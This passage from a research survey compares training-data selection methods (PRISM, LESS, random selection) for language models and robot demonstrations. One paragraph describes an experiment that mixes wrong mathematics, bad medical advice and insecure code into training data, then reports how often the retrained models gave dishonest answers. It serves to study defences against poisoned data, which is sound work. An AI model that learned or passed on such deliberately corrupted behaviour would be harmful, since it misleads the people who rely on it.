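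Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, add a bad response to each reference example, which in effect turns the reference demonstrations back into preference pairs. They weight each pair by

π = p_good / (p_good + p_bad)

where p_good and p_bad are the model's probabilities for the two responses, adjusted for length. A pair that the model already gets right with π = 0.9 has nine times the weight of one with π = 0.1. The Bradley-Terry loss does the opposite and gives most weight to the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Lin and colleagues argue that a small training budget is best spent on behaviour already within the model's reach. They prove that their weighting gives the fastest initial improvement, but only on an objective that itself rewards making likely good responses even likelier.

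They selected 5% of about 270,000 examples, trained four models and measured five scores for each. PRISM beat random selection on 18 of the 20 scores, and LESS on 17. PRISM's average lead was about six points on a multilingual question-answering test but only 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The selected examples may partly teach the short answer format that the question-answering test expects. Heo and colleagues' experiment with a similar pool is another reason for caution, because selection by individual influence did much worse than random selection there.

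All these comparisons use equal amounts of data, not equal compute. Scoring an example by its gradient takes about as much compute as training on it once, so scoring the whole pool takes about 20 times as much as one pass through the selected 5%. A fairer control would use that compute to train on more random examples. LESS's comparison with the full dataset comes closer to this, and the result is encouraging. For robots, it is often right to compare equal numbers of demonstrations, because an operator's time usually costs more than the compute.

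Lin and colleagues also compared influence with grading by a language model. They mixed wrong mathematics, bad medical advice or insecure code into the training data, removed the examples each method flagged, and retrained. Averaged over 20 settings, the models gave dishonest answers 57.2% of the time without filtering, 56.9% after random removal, 57.0% after removal by the language-model judge and 53.1% after removal by PRISM. Removal by LESS left the rate at 57.2%, so influence alone wasn't enough to reduce dishonest answers.

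PRISM had an advantage over the judge because its reference pairs came from the same benchmark that measured dishonesty, while the judge only assessed whether each example looked harmful. The AUC for detecting the harmful examples was 0.63 for the judge and 0.66 for PRISM, and a stronger judge would probably find wrong mathematics much more reliably. But the difference in behaviour was larger than the small difference in detection, which suggests the most obviously bad examples aren't always the ones that change the model most.

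### A better fit where success is visible

The effect-based definition fits robot demonstrations better than it fits preference labels. Whether the box ended up under the shelf is a fact, so the developer doesn't need a reference set of opinions to judge it. If two ways of grasping a cup both work, a score based on success also need not penalise the rarer one, whereas a preference label for the minority's choice counts as an error against a majority-vote reference set.

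Success can still be too narrow a measure. A robot that slams a box into place succeeds as often as one that slides it gently, unless the developer counts roughness as failure. Even when success is visible, the effect of a single demonstration is usually too small to detect, so researchers have to check these scores on groups of demonstrations, as they do for preference labels.

The definition fits demonstrations of tactful replies or good advice less well than it fits preference labels. A preference pair contains a comparison that the developer can check against held-out labels. A demonstration shows only one acceptable response, and the imitation loss penalises a model for giving a different answer that is just as good. To find out whether the trained model's replies are better, the developer still needs preference labels from people who compare them.
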